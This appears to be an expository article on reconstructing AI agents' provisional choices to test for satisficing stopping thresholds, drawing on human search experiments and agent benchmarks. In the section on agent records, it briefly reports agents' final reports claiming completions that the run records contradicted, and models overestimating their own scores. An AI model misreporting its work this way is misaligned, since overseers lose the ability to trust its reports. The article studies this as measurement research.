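# Reconstructing an AI agent's provisional choices to test for a stopping threshold

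## Why a final answer cannot show whether an agent stopped at "good enough"

Satisficing means searching until an option is good enough and then stopping. Herbert Simon described it in 1955 as an alternative to models of choice in which a person weighs every option before deciding. The idea applies easily to AI agents, programs in which a language model works on a task over many steps, running commands and editing files until it submits something. An agent can nearly always write one more draft before submitting. Economists test whether people stop at a threshold by recording which option a person would take at a random moment before the final choice. Agents leave drafts, test results and notes, which provide much of the raw material for a similar test.

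*AgentGA* (Tan, Chin and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that launches coding agents one after another and passes the files of successful agents on to their successors. The paper documents step by step one run in which an agent had to predict demand for rental bikes. The agent inherited a program with a prediction error of 0.250384 (lower is better) and wrote three new versions, each combining more prediction models than the last. Their errors were 0.250148, 0.248274 and 0.248083, and the third version became the final solution.

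The agent's final submission, a program with an error of 0.248083, is consistent with several explanations of why it stopped there. The agent may have considered any error below 0.2482 good enough. It may also have stopped because the prompt asked for three new experiments and it had just finished the third. In its note on that version, the agent wrote that adding six more models had lowered the error and adding eight had raised it, so it took the "sweet spot", which sounds like a search for the best setting. Finally, the surrounding software keeps whichever attempt scored best, so the third version would have become the final one whatever the agent thought of it.

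### Satisficing, maximizing and the reservation level

*Search and Satisficing* (Dean, 2017), a set of lecture slides, explains satisficing with the example of a car buyer. The buyer decides in advance what the car must have, such as an automatic gearbox and a price under $10,000, then walks through the lot and buys the first car that qualifies. If none qualifies, the buyer goes back and takes the best one. A maximizer looks at every car and buys the one with the highest value. The satisficer saves effort but may miss the same model parked one space further on for $1,000 less.

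The reservation level, which Simon called the aspiration level, is the value at or above which a searcher stops. Simon allowed this level to change. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) quotes a passage in which it adjusts over a sequence of choices, so a test that assumes one constant level tests a narrower idea than Simon's. Stopping at a reservation level can be the best policy available when every further look uses time or other resources, as Dean shows under fairly specific assumptions.

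### What final choices can and cannot rule out

Suppose an agent can write four versions of a program, A, B, C and D, which run 1.1, 1.6, 2.0 and 1.3 times as fast as the original. It stops at the first version that is at least 1.5 times as fast. An observer controls which versions are available and sees only the one the agent hands in.

Start with an agent that always works through the versions in alphabetical order.

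| Versions available | The satisficer hands in | A maximizer with the ranking B, C, D, A hands in |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | B | B |
| A, C, D | C | C |
| B, C | B | B |
| A, D | D | D |

In the last row, neither version reaches 1.5, so the satisficer examines both and takes the faster. The two columns also agree on every other combination. A satisficer with a fixed search order makes the same choices as a maximizer that ranks the satisfactory options first, in search order, and then the unsatisfactory ones by value. An observer who does not know what the agent values therefore cannot tell from its choices which of the two it is.

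Now suppose the order in which the agent reaches the versions can change from one occasion to the next. The agent hands in B when all four versions are available, and C when only B and C are. No single ranking produces both choices, but satisficing explains them if the agent reached B first on one occasion and C first on the other. The same kind of explanation could explain any other choice too. If the agent had handed in A, the slowest of the four, the observer could set the threshold at 1.0, which makes every version good enough, and say that the agent reached A first. *Economic Insights from "Neuroeconomic" Data* (Caplin and Dean, 2008) makes the general point that a model of search with a stopping rule can account for any set of final choices as long as nobody sees the search.

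Measuring the value of each option, which is often possible with programs, helps a little. It shows that B was a mistake when C was available, which rules out an agent that examined every option and picked the fastest. It also gives an upper bound on the threshold, since an agent that follows a reservation rule and submits B instead of C must have a threshold of 1.6 or lower. But no final choice gives a lower bound, and the upper bound holds only if the agent follows a reservation rule, which is the assumption being tested. The agent may instead have missed C because it ran out of steps, mismeasured C, or never thought of it.

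An observer has little reason to assume that an AI agent works in a fixed order, because the same starting point can lead to very different work. In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or modify other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out one commission three times under the same conditions and scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 out of 100. These scores are consistent both with a stopping threshold below 32 and with no threshold.

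More runs and better averages do not solve the problem, because quite different stopping rules can produce the same score. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave question-answering agents a search tool that the researchers could make fail. In one condition, the prompt stated how many steps the agent had. In another, the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools and carries out its actions) forced an answer after the agent had judged five results in a row useless. The model Qwen3-8B succeeded 46.4% of the time with the stated budget and 47.4% with the forced answer. The difference between the two rules showed only when the researchers doubled the budget and the agents that had been told their budget waited for the new deadline.

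*Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) gives a simpler example from software repair. Two agents make the same correct edit at step 10. Both receive the same credit, although one submits at once and the other takes 40 more steps to run tests and reread its changes.

### The records an agent leaves

A final choice doesn't show the search that led to it. Dean imagines following a shopper around a stereo store and repeatedly asking which stereo the shopper would buy if they had to choose now. Each answer is a provisional choice, and the sequence of answers, ending with the final choice, is choice-process data. A satisficer's sequence is recognizable because the value of the provisional choice only rises and the search ends once that value reaches the reservation level.

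Economists can also record which options a person looked at and in what order. In a second lecture, *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, Dean (2017) derives the prediction that a satisficer should choose the last option examined, unless the satisficer examined them all. The bike-rental agent fits this prediction because it chose its third and last version, but any agent that kept improving until it had used up its three experiments would fit it too.

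For an AI agent, both kinds of evidence would come from the trajectory, which is the full record of a run, including its messages, actions, tool results and file changes.

The reasoning trace is the text a model writes to work through a problem before it acts or answers. A candidate answer may appear in it long before the agent commits to one. Zhang and colleagues found that agents often indicate in their next thought, though not always explicitly, whether the latest search result was useful.

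Many agents also keep notes files. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave its autonomous research agents a file for the current plan, a durable log that a new agent could use to continue the work, and a folder for variants, run logs and ideas. At first, the company left most of the folder's layout to the agents but gave them an example, which they copied almost exactly, leaving some of the folders empty. A tidy heading in a notes file may therefore reflect the instructions more than the agent's preferences.

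Code revisions are harder to embellish. Cim and colleagues saved the code after every step and later tested each distinct version, without giving the agent any of the results. The saved versions show what code existed at each step, but not what the agent thought of it. If the code at step 20 contained a half-finished edit, for example, the agent probably would not have submitted it then.

Interim submissions come closer to a choice. In AgentSWE, a builder can submit a snapshot, a saved copy of its work, at any time and receive a score. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for speeding up scientific programs, lets agents test candidate programs repeatedly before the final submission. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), which also measures program speed, stores every program that an agent tests or submits. But an agent can test a program without preferring it, and the latest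 version, the best version so far and the version the agent would submit can be three different programs. *Accelerate Bench* compared 70 pairs of consecutive correct candidates and found that only 26 of the newer programs set a new best. In 206 of 480 runs, the agent explicitly restored or selected an earlier candidate.

An agent's account of why it stopped also needs checking, although asking for one would be easier than reconstructing its choices. Wang and colleagues compared final reports with the runs behind them and found that 6 of 42 reports on newly built agents and 3 of 19 reports on optimization tasks claimed completions that the run's records contradicted.

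### From the human experiment to an agent's run

The method comes from an experiment in *Search and Satisficing*, in which Caplin, Dean and Martin had students choose among dollar amounts written as arithmetic expressions and recorded their selections as they changed. Most parts of the experiment have a counterpart in an agent's run.

| Part of the experiment | For a student | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
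| Option | A sum in words, such as "four plus eight minus four" | One version of a program, or one candidate answer |
| Choice set | 10, 20 or 40 sums on a screen | Every version the agent could write |
| Current selection | The sum the student has clicked | The version the agent would hand in if it had to stop now |
| Value | The dollar amount | A score, such as speed or prediction error |
| Submit button | Ends the round with the current selection | The action that ends the run |

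The comparison between the student and the agent is weakest for the choice set. A student could in principle work out all 40 sums, and the experimenter knows which is largest. An agent creates its options as it goes, and usually nobody knows the best program it might have written. A satisficing agent therefore rarely runs out of options and has to take the best one it has seen, unless the researcher supplies a closed list.

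A sum is worth the same to the student and to the experimenter, but an agent often sees only a development score, from the cases it can test, while its work is judged by a hidden score on other cases. In AgentSWE, eleven runs that ended with development scores of 90 or more averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. If such an agent has a threshold, it can apply it only to the development score, so a researcher who looks for the threshold in the hidden scores may well find nothing.

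When a student presses the submit button, the current selection becomes the choice. In AgentSWE, what counts as the final answer depends on the type of task. For newly built agents, the benchmark takes the workspace as the builder left it. For changes to existing software, it takes the last accepted submission, and for optimization tasks, it takes the accepted snapshot with the highest development score. Under that last rule, as in the bike-rental run, the final program reflects the harness's selection rule and may not reflect the agent's preference.

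The inquiry must establish whether the record contains a reservation level, a value that separates the moments when the agent continued from those when it stopped, and whether the agent stopped because it reached that level or for another reason that happened to coincide with it. One run cannot settle either question. Whenever the last version is also the best, a level set between the last two values fits the record perfectly. In the bike-rental run, any error threshold between 0.248083 and 0.248274 would fit, even if the agent had a fixed rule of stopping after three versions.

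As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied the full method to AI agents, though the closest ones each use part of it. Cim and colleagues have the sequence of revisions but score each one only as correct or incorrect. Liu and colleagues use graded values, but for the programs an agent tested, which may not be the ones it would have submitted. Zhang and colleagues separate what an agent judges from what it does, but the judgments concern the usefulness of search results, not the value of the agent's current answer. No agent in these studies was warned that its choice might count at a random moment. That warning gave the students a reason to keep their best option selected throughout.

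## The original experiment: choices recorded at a random moment

Recording provisional choices is useful only if some sequences of choices would count against satisficing. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, worked out which sequences those are. An observer can apply their theory without knowing how much a person values each option or the order in which the person looks at them. Caplin and colleagues designed the student experiment to collect the kind of record needed to apply the theory.

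### What a switch reveals

Suppose a person is choosing from a set of options. After t periods of thought, an observer can see C(t), the person's provisional choice. The observer cannot see S(t), the set of options that the person has examined so far. A record fits sequential search if there is a utility function u, which gives each option a fixed number for how much the person values it, and a series of examined sets that meet two conditions at every t:

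- S(t) ⊆ S(t + 1), so the examined set can grow but never shrink.
- C(t) = argmax u(x) over all x in S(t), so the provisional choice is the best option examined so far.

The definition leaves open when the person stops and why.

Under sequential search, a switch from y to x reveals that the person prefers x to y, which a final choice of x alone would not. The person must have examined y to select it, and the set of examined options never shrinks, so y was still in that set when the person switched to x.

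Caplin and Dean prove that a record fits sequential search if and only if the preferences revealed in this way contain no cycles. (The theory also lets a person hold two options at once, which counts as indifference, and a cycle made up entirely of indifferences does no harm.)

The simplest sequence that breaks the rule is x; y; x. The switch to y reveals that y is better than x, and the switch back reveals the opposite, so no fixed utility function can produce both. Choices from several sets can also form a cycle. Suppose a person switches from y to x when choosing between those two, from z to y in a second set, and from x to z in a third. Each record fits a fixed utility function, but the three together do not.

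Coding agents produce sequences that look like x; y; x when they restore an earlier program, as they often did in *Accelerate Bench*. Such a sequence is inconsistent with sequential search only if the agent would have submitted y at the time and was not merely testing it.

### Adding a reservation level

Reservation-based search is sequential search with a stopping rule. An option is satisfactory if its utility is at least ρ, a number called the reservation level. The person examines options until they find a satisfactory one or have examined the whole set.

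The rule can be tested only if it requires people both to stop at a satisfactory option and to examine the whole set when no option is satisfactory. With only the first requirement, an observer could explain any sequential search by setting ρ so high that no option is satisfactory. With only the second, the observer could do the same by setting ρ so low that every option is satisfactory.

Here is a pair of records that fits sequential search but not reservation-based search:

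- From the set {x, y}, the person selects x, switches to y and stops.
- From the set {x, y, z}, the person selects x and stops.

Sequential search allows this, since the person may have looked only at x in the larger set. But in the smaller set the person switched from x to y, which shows that y is better than x and that x is below the reservation level, because the person kept searching while holding it. A person who follows the stopping rule would end on x in the larger set only if nothing there was satisfactory, and would then have examined all three options, including y, which they prefer to x. An agent would break the rule in the same way if it replaced a slow program with a better version in one run but submitted the slow program in another run where the better version was still available.

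The example shows how a final choice can become informative again. Anyone who ends on an option below the reservation level must have examined the whole set, so the final choice is better than everything else in it. Caplin and Dean use this to list the options that must lie below ρ. It contains every option that the person has ever moved on from. When one of these is the final choice from a set, the list also includes every other option in that set. Choosing one option over another reveals a preference whenever at least one of the two is on the list. If the chosen option is on the list, the person examined the whole set, so it is the best option there. If only the rejected option is on the list, the chosen option is either satisfactory, and so better than the rejected one, or the best of a fully examined set.

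By the second of the two main theorems, a record fits reservation-based search if and only if these additional preferences, combined with those from switches, contain no cycles.

The theory uses one value of ρ for all choice sets, but Caplin and Dean point out that ρ could depend on something the person sees immediately, such as the number of options. The experiment therefore estimates a separate value for each type of set.

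A version of the theory with a random search order implies the same conditions and also makes a prediction about repeated choices. The final choice should vary between occasions when a set contains several satisfactory options, and stay the same when it contains none. An AI agent that searches in a different order each time it attempts a task could in principle show this pattern, if the available options stay the same.

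### How the experiment worked

Caplin and Dean (2010), in *Enhanced Choice Experiments*, explain why the options were amounts of money. Everyone prefers more money to less, so the researchers knew the ranking of the options in advance, while the students had to work it out by calculating the sums. With known values, the no-cycle condition for sequential search is simply that the value of the selected option must never fall.

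Caplin and colleagues recruited undergraduates at New York University. They wrote the sums in words because students made almost no mistakes with numerals. Each sum had either 3 or 7 operations (additions or subtractions), so with the three set sizes there were six types of choice set. The researchers drew the values from an exponential distribution with a mean of about $4 and a maximum of $35, and showed the students a graph of the distribution. They built the sums so that neither the first number nor the largest number in a sum helped predict its total.

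Every round began with a $0 option selected. Students could change their selection as often as they wanted. A computer drew a random moment within the 120-second round, and the option selected at that moment became the student's choice. Students did not learn which moment counted until the round had ended. Pressing the submit button early had the same effect as keeping the current selection until time ran out. At the end of the session, the researchers paid each student for two of the recorded choices, plus $10 for showing up.

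Any delay in selecting a better option could therefore cost a student money. The researchers made early moments more likely than late ones so that the incentive applied from the start. In a survey afterwards, 58 of the 76 students said directly that they had always kept their preferred option selected, and others implied it.

The 76 students faced 1,066 choice sets. The researchers dropped 94 rounds in which the student did not press the submit button in time, because the last selection in those rounds might not have been a finished decision. In 67% of rounds, students switched at least once after leaving the $0 option, and the average number of such switches was 1.4. In the remaining third, students made no such switch, so they could not have violated sequential search by moving to a lower-value option.

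### Most switches went upward

Few people follow any rule perfectly, so the researchers measured how closely each student followed a given rule. They used the Houtman–Maks index, the largest share of observations consistent with that rule. Suppose the rule is that each new selection must be worth more than the last, and a student selects options worth $4, $9, $7 and $12 in that order. Removing the $7 selection leaves a sequence that only rises, so three of the four observations are consistent and the index is 0.75.

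Almost 70% of the students had an index above 0.9, and more than 40% had one above 0.95. A student who rarely switches can score well by luck, so Caplin and colleagues compared each student with 1,000 simulated students who made the same number of selections at random. Of the 76 students, 68 scored higher than 95% of their simulated counterparts. The researchers treated these 68 as sequential searchers and used their choices to estimate reservation levels.

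The number depends somewhat on the measure. When the researchers measured how many dollars a student lost by switching to worse options, instead of counting those switches, 62 students passed the same test. The students rarely switched to a worse option, but when they did, the loss was sometimes large. In their 2010 account, Caplin and Dean used a looser cutoff, at the 75th percentile, and counted 72 sequential searchers.

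The table below gives the main results for each type of choice set. "Rising values" is the Houtman–Maks index for sequential search. The last column applies the same index to the stopping rule, giving the share of decisions in which students kept searching below the estimated reservation level or stopped above it.

| Options | Operations per sum | Missed the best option | Rising values | Estimated reservation level | Fit of the stopping rule |
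|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11% | 97% | $9.54 | 90% |
| 20 | 3 | 26% | 94% | $11.18 | 87% |
| 40 | 3 | 38% | 95% | $15.54 | 82% |
| 10 | 7 | 47% | 84% | $6.36 | 81% |
| 20 | 7 | 59% | 82% | $9.95 | 78% |
| 40 | 7 | 81% | 86% | $10.84 | 78% |

Students missed the best option far more often as the sets grew, but their switches were about as consistent in sets of 40 as in sets of 10. This fits students comparing options fairly well but stopping before they had seen them all. But longer sums reduced consistency by roughly 10 percentage points, so some mistakes with seven operations probably came from bad arithmetic.

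### Where students stopped

Students usually kept searching when their current selection had a low value and stopped when it had a high one. Caplin and colleagues grouped the rounds by the number of switches and plotted the average value of each successive selection. In each of the six types of choice set, they could draw a line between the averages at which students kept searching and the higher averages at which students stopped.

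To estimate the reservation level, they assumed that it was the same for all students facing the same type of set, with some random variation from one decision to the next. The estimates range from $6.36 for students facing 10 long sums to $15.54 for students facing 40 short ones. About one option in five is worth at least $6.36, but only about one in fifty is worth at least $15.54, so students were much more demanding with the 40 short sums.

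The reservation level fell when the sums were longer, at every set size. This makes sense if longer sums make each further look seem like more effort. The level also rose with the number of options, which is harder to explain. In a standard model of optimal search, where a person knows the distribution of values and every look takes the same effort, the best reservation level does not depend on the number of options. The researchers suggest that students may have been following a habit from everyday life. Shoppers who don't know what is on offer learn by looking around a large store, but these students had already seen the distribution.

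The estimated levels account for about 86% of decisions with short sums and 78% with long ones. Caplin and colleagues compare these figures with the 50% expected if students stopped or continued at random. Any rule that makes stopping more likely at higher values would also beat 50%, so the fit shows that value strongly affected when students stopped, but it is weaker evidence that they had a sharp threshold.

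### Why a time limit or bad arithmetic does not explain the results

A student could also follow a reservation time, which means searching for a set period, say 40 seconds, and then taking the best option found, whatever its value. To test this, Caplin and colleagues redrew their graphs with the time of each selection in place of its value. If students had followed a common time limit, they would have continued searching before it and stopped after it, regardless of how many switches they had made.

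The graphs generally showed no such moment. Students who happened to find a high value with their first selection stopped quickly, and students who switched several times took much longer. This pattern is expected if students stopped at a reservation level, because a lucky searcher reaches it sooner. The comparison is evidence against a fixed time as the main stopping rule, but because it uses averages for each type of set, it doesn't rule out that students became more willing to stop as time went on.

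The researchers also considered whether students examined every option but made arithmetic mistakes. In this model, a student calculates each option's value with a random error and picks the option with the highest result. The researchers estimated how large the errors would have to be to explain the final choices in each type of set.

The errors were implausibly large. For sets of 40 short sums, each requiring only three additions or subtractions, the range from one standard deviation below the true value to one above it was about $7, although the average option was worth only $4.

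Even with errors of this size, the model predicted too few mistakes. When choosing from sets of 40 long sums, the simulated students missed the best option 44% of the time and lost an average of $2.48, compared with 81% and $8.30 for the real students. The simulated students also switched to worse options much more often than the real ones in all six types of set.

This last comparison is possible only because the experiment recorded provisional choices. Arithmetic errors can't fully explain the results, but the lower consistency with long sums suggests that many students did make them.

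### What the selections leave out

Caplin and colleagues could be sure that a student had examined every option the student selected, but they could not tell whether the student had rejected an unselected option or never examined it. If a student miscalculated a $14 sum as $6 and moved on, the record would look the same as if the student had never reached that sum.

The researchers could partly fill this gap for students who worked down the screen. They classified 53% of the students as top-to-bottom searchers because their later selections tended to be further down. If such a student selects the tenth option, they should have examined the nine above it, and the tenth should be worth more than any of them. This held in about 92% of cases with short sums, but only about 58% with long sums. Even students who generally went from top to bottom seem to have skipped or misjudged many of the harder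 sums, which a test based only on their selections would not have revealed.

Students who worked from the top did worse when the best option was near the bottom. In a separate experiment with 21 students and sums of one to nine operations, some tended to go from simple sums to complex ones instead, and several combined the two habits.

The threshold fit some students much better than others. For most students, the estimated levels correctly described more than 75% of decisions, but a few had extremely low scores. Leaving out the six students with scores below 50% barely changed the estimates; the largest change was from $9.54 to $10.31. A low score does not necessarily mean that a student had no threshold, because the researchers compared everyone with a level shared by the whole group. If the group's level was $11, a student who consistently stopped at $5 would fit badly despite following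 their own threshold exactly.

### Later tests with fuller records of search

Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, recorded what people looked at as well as what they selected. They tracked the eyes of 41 hungry students who had three seconds to choose a snack from a screen showing 4, 9 or 16. The students had already rated every snack from −5 to 5, so the researchers knew the value of each item a student looked at.

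If a student has a reservation level, the chance that a look ends the search should be near zero for snacks below that level and jump to 100% at it. Instead, the chance rose gradually with the snack's value and never went above 50%, even though the researchers counted only looks that ended within the first two seconds, when students still had time left.

Averaging over students with different thresholds could turn several sharp jumps into a gradual slope, but it explains much less well why students kept looking at least half the time after seeing a snack with the highest possible rating. A mixed rule, in which the chance of stopping rises with both the best value seen so far and the time spent, fits the data better. Such a rule could still have produced a clear relationship between value and stopping in the 2011 experiment with sums. But looking at one more familiar snack takes about a third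 of a second, while working out one more sum takes real effort, so students had less reason to stop early with the snacks.

Online shopping provides evidence from outside the laboratory. De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest (2009), in *Testing Models of Consumer Search using Data on Web Browsing*, studied which online bookstores people visited in the week before buying a book. A shopper with a fixed reservation price would buy from the last store they visited, unless they had tried every store they knew, but many shoppers went back to an earlier one. The version published in 2012 also reported that the prices people found did not affect whether they kept searching. De los Santos and colleagues concluded that shoppers behaved more as if they had decided in advance how many stores to visit.

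This is fairly weak evidence against satisficing. People visited only about 1.3 stores on average, so there were few decisions to continue or stop. The researchers also saw the price only where someone made a purchase, and had to infer the other stores' prices. Dean notes in his lectures that the data have little power to distinguish between the models.

de Lara and Dean (2024), in *Rational Choice Overload*, returned to sums but changed the experiment so that they could see the search itself. They recruited 621 people online and gave them a default option worth 6 points, with either 1, 10, 15 or 20 alternatives hidden behind it. Participants uncovered the alternatives one at a time in a fixed order, with a delay of about three seconds between them, and could stop whenever they wanted. The researchers therefore knew exactly which options a participant could not have examined.

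The experiment tested whether people choose the default more often when they have more alternatives. A fixed reservation level cannot produce this effect. If a person with such a level turns down the default in a small set, the default must be below the level and the set must contain something better. Both facts remain true when the set gets larger. The person would keep searching until an option reached the level or the alternatives ran out, and in either case would choose something better than the default.

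The participants did not behave this way. When a set contained something better than the default, the 307 participants who did not know whether it came from a good or a bad distribution of values still took the default 9% of the time in sets of two and between 38% and 44% of the time in larger sets. Half of the increase came from people who began to search but gave up before reaching a better option, and only about an eighth came from people who never started. The rest came from people who uncovered a better option but still took the default, either because they miscalculated the better option's value or because they never calculated it.

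Participants were more likely to have stopped once they had uncovered something better than the default, which is consistent with satisficing. They were also more likely to have stopped after uncovering more options, and when the values they had seen suggested that the set was bad. De Lara and Dean conclude that people became less demanding as they grew tired and as they learned that the remaining options were probably poor.

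The other 314 participants knew that all values came from one distribution, so they could not infer anything about the remaining values from low ones. In this group, larger sets increased how often people chose the default by less, partly because people chose it more often in the sets of two, and low values were less predictive of when people stopped. The students in 2011 had also known the distribution. This may partly explain why their reservation levels were relatively stable, and people who have to discover what is available might well adjust their levels as they search.

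van Baal (2026), in *The Consumer's Reservation Price as an Adaptive Aspiration Level*, measured such adjustments directly. In an online experiment, 428 participants visited simulated sellers one after another to buy a product. Before the first visit, and after each visit that did not end in a purchase, they stated the most they were willing to pay. Under the rules of the procedure, a random draw then set a price, and a participant would buy at that price if it was no higher than the stated maximum. Overstating the maximum risked paying too much, and understating it risked missing a good price, so participants did best by answering honestly.

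Their answers moved toward the lowest price they had found so far. Someone who hoped to pay €600 for a refrigerator but found prices of €800 and €1,000 might become willing to pay €750, and then accept an offer of €720. In 9.7% of purchases, participants returned to a price they had turned down earlier. A rise in their reservation price since then can explain such a return, even when some sellers remain unvisited.

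## Choosing a task on which a threshold could show

On many tasks, an agent with a reservation level would leave the same record as an agent without one. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a task that values options on a graded scale, leaves room to improve after the first acceptable option, and imposes a penalty for each further option. The agent must also switch its choice several times per run and decide when to stop.

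*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with most of these features. It has 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, speeding up a database and training a small language model to solve chess puzzles. An agent gets a starting solution, between 4 and 18 hours to work, and guidance that usually includes test cases. Separate software then scores the final version on hidden cases. The scores are continuous and no task has a pass mark, so the agent has to decide when to stop. Fourteen models made eight attempts at each task.

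### Why pass/fail grading cannot locate a threshold

Suppose an agent repairs a program and scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. It keeps working while its score is 0 and submits when its score is 1. Reservation levels of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 all fit this record. Repeating the task a thousand times would not narrow the range, because no run can score between 0 and 1.

A maximizer would behave the same way. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) considers a searcher who pays to open boxes that each contain either a high reward or nothing. The searcher should stop at the first high reward, because no other box can contain anything better.

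An agent doing pass/fail work can still have a threshold for how confident it must be before it stops. In a task from *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), one of several boxes contains a prize, and each box the agent checks multiplies its eventual reward by a discount, say 0.9. With that discount, the agent does best to pick a box without further checks once it is more than 90% sure the prize is there. This threshold doesn't show how good a result would have to be for the agent to stop if results varied in quality.

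On a graded scale, the threshold must be above the highest value at which the agent continued and no higher than the lowest value at which it stopped. The more values a task can produce near the threshold, the more precisely these bounds can locate it.

### Room to improve and a reason to stop

An agent that stops at the highest possible value could be a satisficer or a maximizer, so the task must still have better options available when the agent reaches the first acceptable one. Cole and colleagues rejected tasks on which a leading agent already got, on average, two-thirds of the way from the starting solution to their estimate of the best attainable result. On the tasks they kept, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 54.6% of that distance.

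A cap on the score can remove room for improvement. In one task, agents rearrange a program's functions so that it loads less memory at startup, and the scoring formula gives full marks for any saving above a certain size. In a follow-up experiment, every full-length run by GPT-6.1 Sol reached the cap on the cases it could test. The capped score cannot reveal a threshold in those runs, although the uncapped saving might.

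Caplin and colleagues faced a related problem with their students. A student who made no further selections might have stopped searching, or might have kept looking and found nothing better. The researchers therefore did not count a stop if the student had already selected the best option in the set.

Each further option must also cost something. *BEACON* (2025), a paper on how many answers to sample from a language model, gives the formula behind the standard model of optimal search. With F as the known distribution of values and c as the constant cost of each look, the best reservation level r is the one at which the expected improvement from one more look equals its cost:

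c = ∫ (y − r) dF(y), over all values y above r.

If there is no penalty for looking further, the searcher should continue as long as any improvement is possible. As the penalty rises, the stopping threshold r falls. *OWE-Bench* is weak on this point because it doesn't lower an agent's score for using more time or tokens. An agent that stops early may be treating its own effort as a penalty, but a researcher doesn't know how large that penalty is.

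A run with no switches gives only an upper bound on the level, as a final choice does. Long engineering tasks usually give more information. In half-length runs of *OWE-Bench*, the median number of submissions ranged from five to nine across models.

Finally, the stop must be the agent's own decision. In *OWE-Bench*, 91% of attempts ended with the agent's own final submission, though some models paced themselves by the stated time limit. The prompt also should not name a target, because an agent asked to double a program's speed reveals little about its own standards by stopping once it has done so.

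### Which scale to use

For a single task, any scale that keeps the options in the same order can be used to test whether an agent follows a reservation rule. For example, accepting any program that finishes within 10 seconds is the same rule as accepting any program that can run at least six times a minute.

Once a researcher allows for noise, the spacing of the scale matters. Caplin and colleagues assumed that the random variation in a student's reservation level was the same size everywhere on the dollar scale. This is harder to justify for engineering scores. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of packing 26 circles into a square, where the score is the sum of their radii. Raising the score from 1 to 2 is trivial, but raising it from 2.634 to 2.635 set a record.

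Some *OWE-Bench* tasks use a logarithmic scale, on which an agent earns 0.23 points each time it halves the remaining distance to an estimated limit. An agent has 0.23 points after closing half the distance and 0.46 after closing three-quarters. This scale probably matches the difficulty of further progress better than one that counts every percentage point equally.

Scores from different tasks are harder to combine. Cole and colleagues set the starting solution at 0% and the ceiling at 100%, but the ceiling is an exact answer in only six tasks. In the others it is an engineering estimate, a margin beyond the best known result, the result of a reference solution, or a target that the task's designers chose. A score of 60% can therefore mean different things in different tasks, so a researcher should estimate a level for each task before looking for one that holds across tasks.

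### The value the agent believes it has

An agent can apply a threshold only to its own estimate of what its work is worth. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models contracts to solve coding problems, with $1 for success and a $1 penalty for failure. The models' decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. Suppose a model accepts any contract that it thinks has at least a 50% chance of success, and it always overestimates by 20 percentage points. A researcher who looked only at the true chances would put its threshold at 30%.

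The error can also change during a run. When Barkan and colleagues asked models for estimates after every step of longer software repairs, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident during the task. If their estimates of quality also became increasingly inflated, a constant threshold would seem to fall when the researcher measured it in true values.

In *OWE-Bench*, Cole and colleagues could compare development and hidden scores on 21 engineering tasks. The final versions' development scores were about 18 points higher than their hidden scores. They also gave each model the log of its finished run and asked it to forecast the hidden score. All fourteen models overestimated, by 21 points on average.

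A threshold estimated from hidden scores would therefore be well below the score at which the agent thought it was stopping. Development scores approximate the agent's belief better. When agents knew their development scores, their estimates were 18.5 points above the hidden scores, close to the 20.4-point difference between development and hidden scores on those tasks. They seem to have expected to do about as well on the hidden cases as on the ones they had tested.

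The forecasts are less useful for this purpose because the models made them after the run. An estimate made during the run would be closer to what the model believed when it decided to stop. Claude Opus 5.5, which read all the logs for Cole and colleagues, found such an estimate in 89% of runs.

If an agent overestimated every version by the same amount, its threshold would only shift. Misjudging which versions were better would be a more serious problem for the test. A random attempt had a hidden score of 25.8 on average. Choosing the best of eight attempts by development score raised this to 32.2, and choosing by hidden score raised it to 38.0, so development scores captured about half of the possible gain. The models' forecasts captured 41%, so they also contained information about which attempts were better.

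Development scores also ranked the fourteen models in almost the same order as hidden scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.96. But a threshold test compares versions within one run, and in a follow-up on two tasks, the correlation within runs was only 0.63. An agent could switch to a version that was better by every measure available to it and still appear, from the hidden scores, to have chosen a worse one.

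Tasks differ greatly in this respect. The last column below gives the share of the possible gain that development scores captured.

| Task | Development score minus hidden score | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a language model's attention calculations | 0.0 | 100% |
| Training a model on chess puzzles | 0.1 | 99% |
| Designing concrete buildings | 3.1 | 74% |
| Designing an aircraft | 13.2 | 83% |
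| Compressing database changes into a script | 54.3 | 7% |
| Filling cloud gaps in satellite images | 69.9 | 9% |
| Detecting faults in machine bearings | 66.9 | 0% |

The first three tasks suit a threshold test best because the agent can measure something close to the real value of its work. In the aircraft task, the agent cannot calculate its development score directly, so the researcher would need some other record of how good the agent judged its work to be. The bearing task is useless for this test because every final version had a perfect development score.

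### When the best option is known

The best possible result of an engineering task is usually unknown, so an agent has to guess how much it could still improve its own. In the database-script task, Opus stopped about an hour early because it believed there was little left to gain. A guess like that could lead an agent to stop at almost any score.

A researcher who builds the menu knows every option on it. Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026), in *CAVEAT*, sent shopping agents to simulated online stores in which exactly one product best met the user's request. The largest menus had 2,112 products on 88 pages. When the store promoted other products, all 50 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol ended on the first page with a product that met the requirements but was not the best. Without the promotion, the model found the best product 90% of the time, so it was able to do the task.

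This looks like satisficing, but the agents may also have valued promoted products more highly. Li and colleagues tested this in smaller menus by moving one inferior product to a sponsored position near the top. Before the move, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. After the move, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48. A menu for measuring thresholds should therefore have no promotional labels and list the options in random order.

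The task should also give each option a single value. When a request named two preferences without ranking them, the agents mostly bought the product they had seen that best met the preference mentioned first.

### Why a list of sums would not serve

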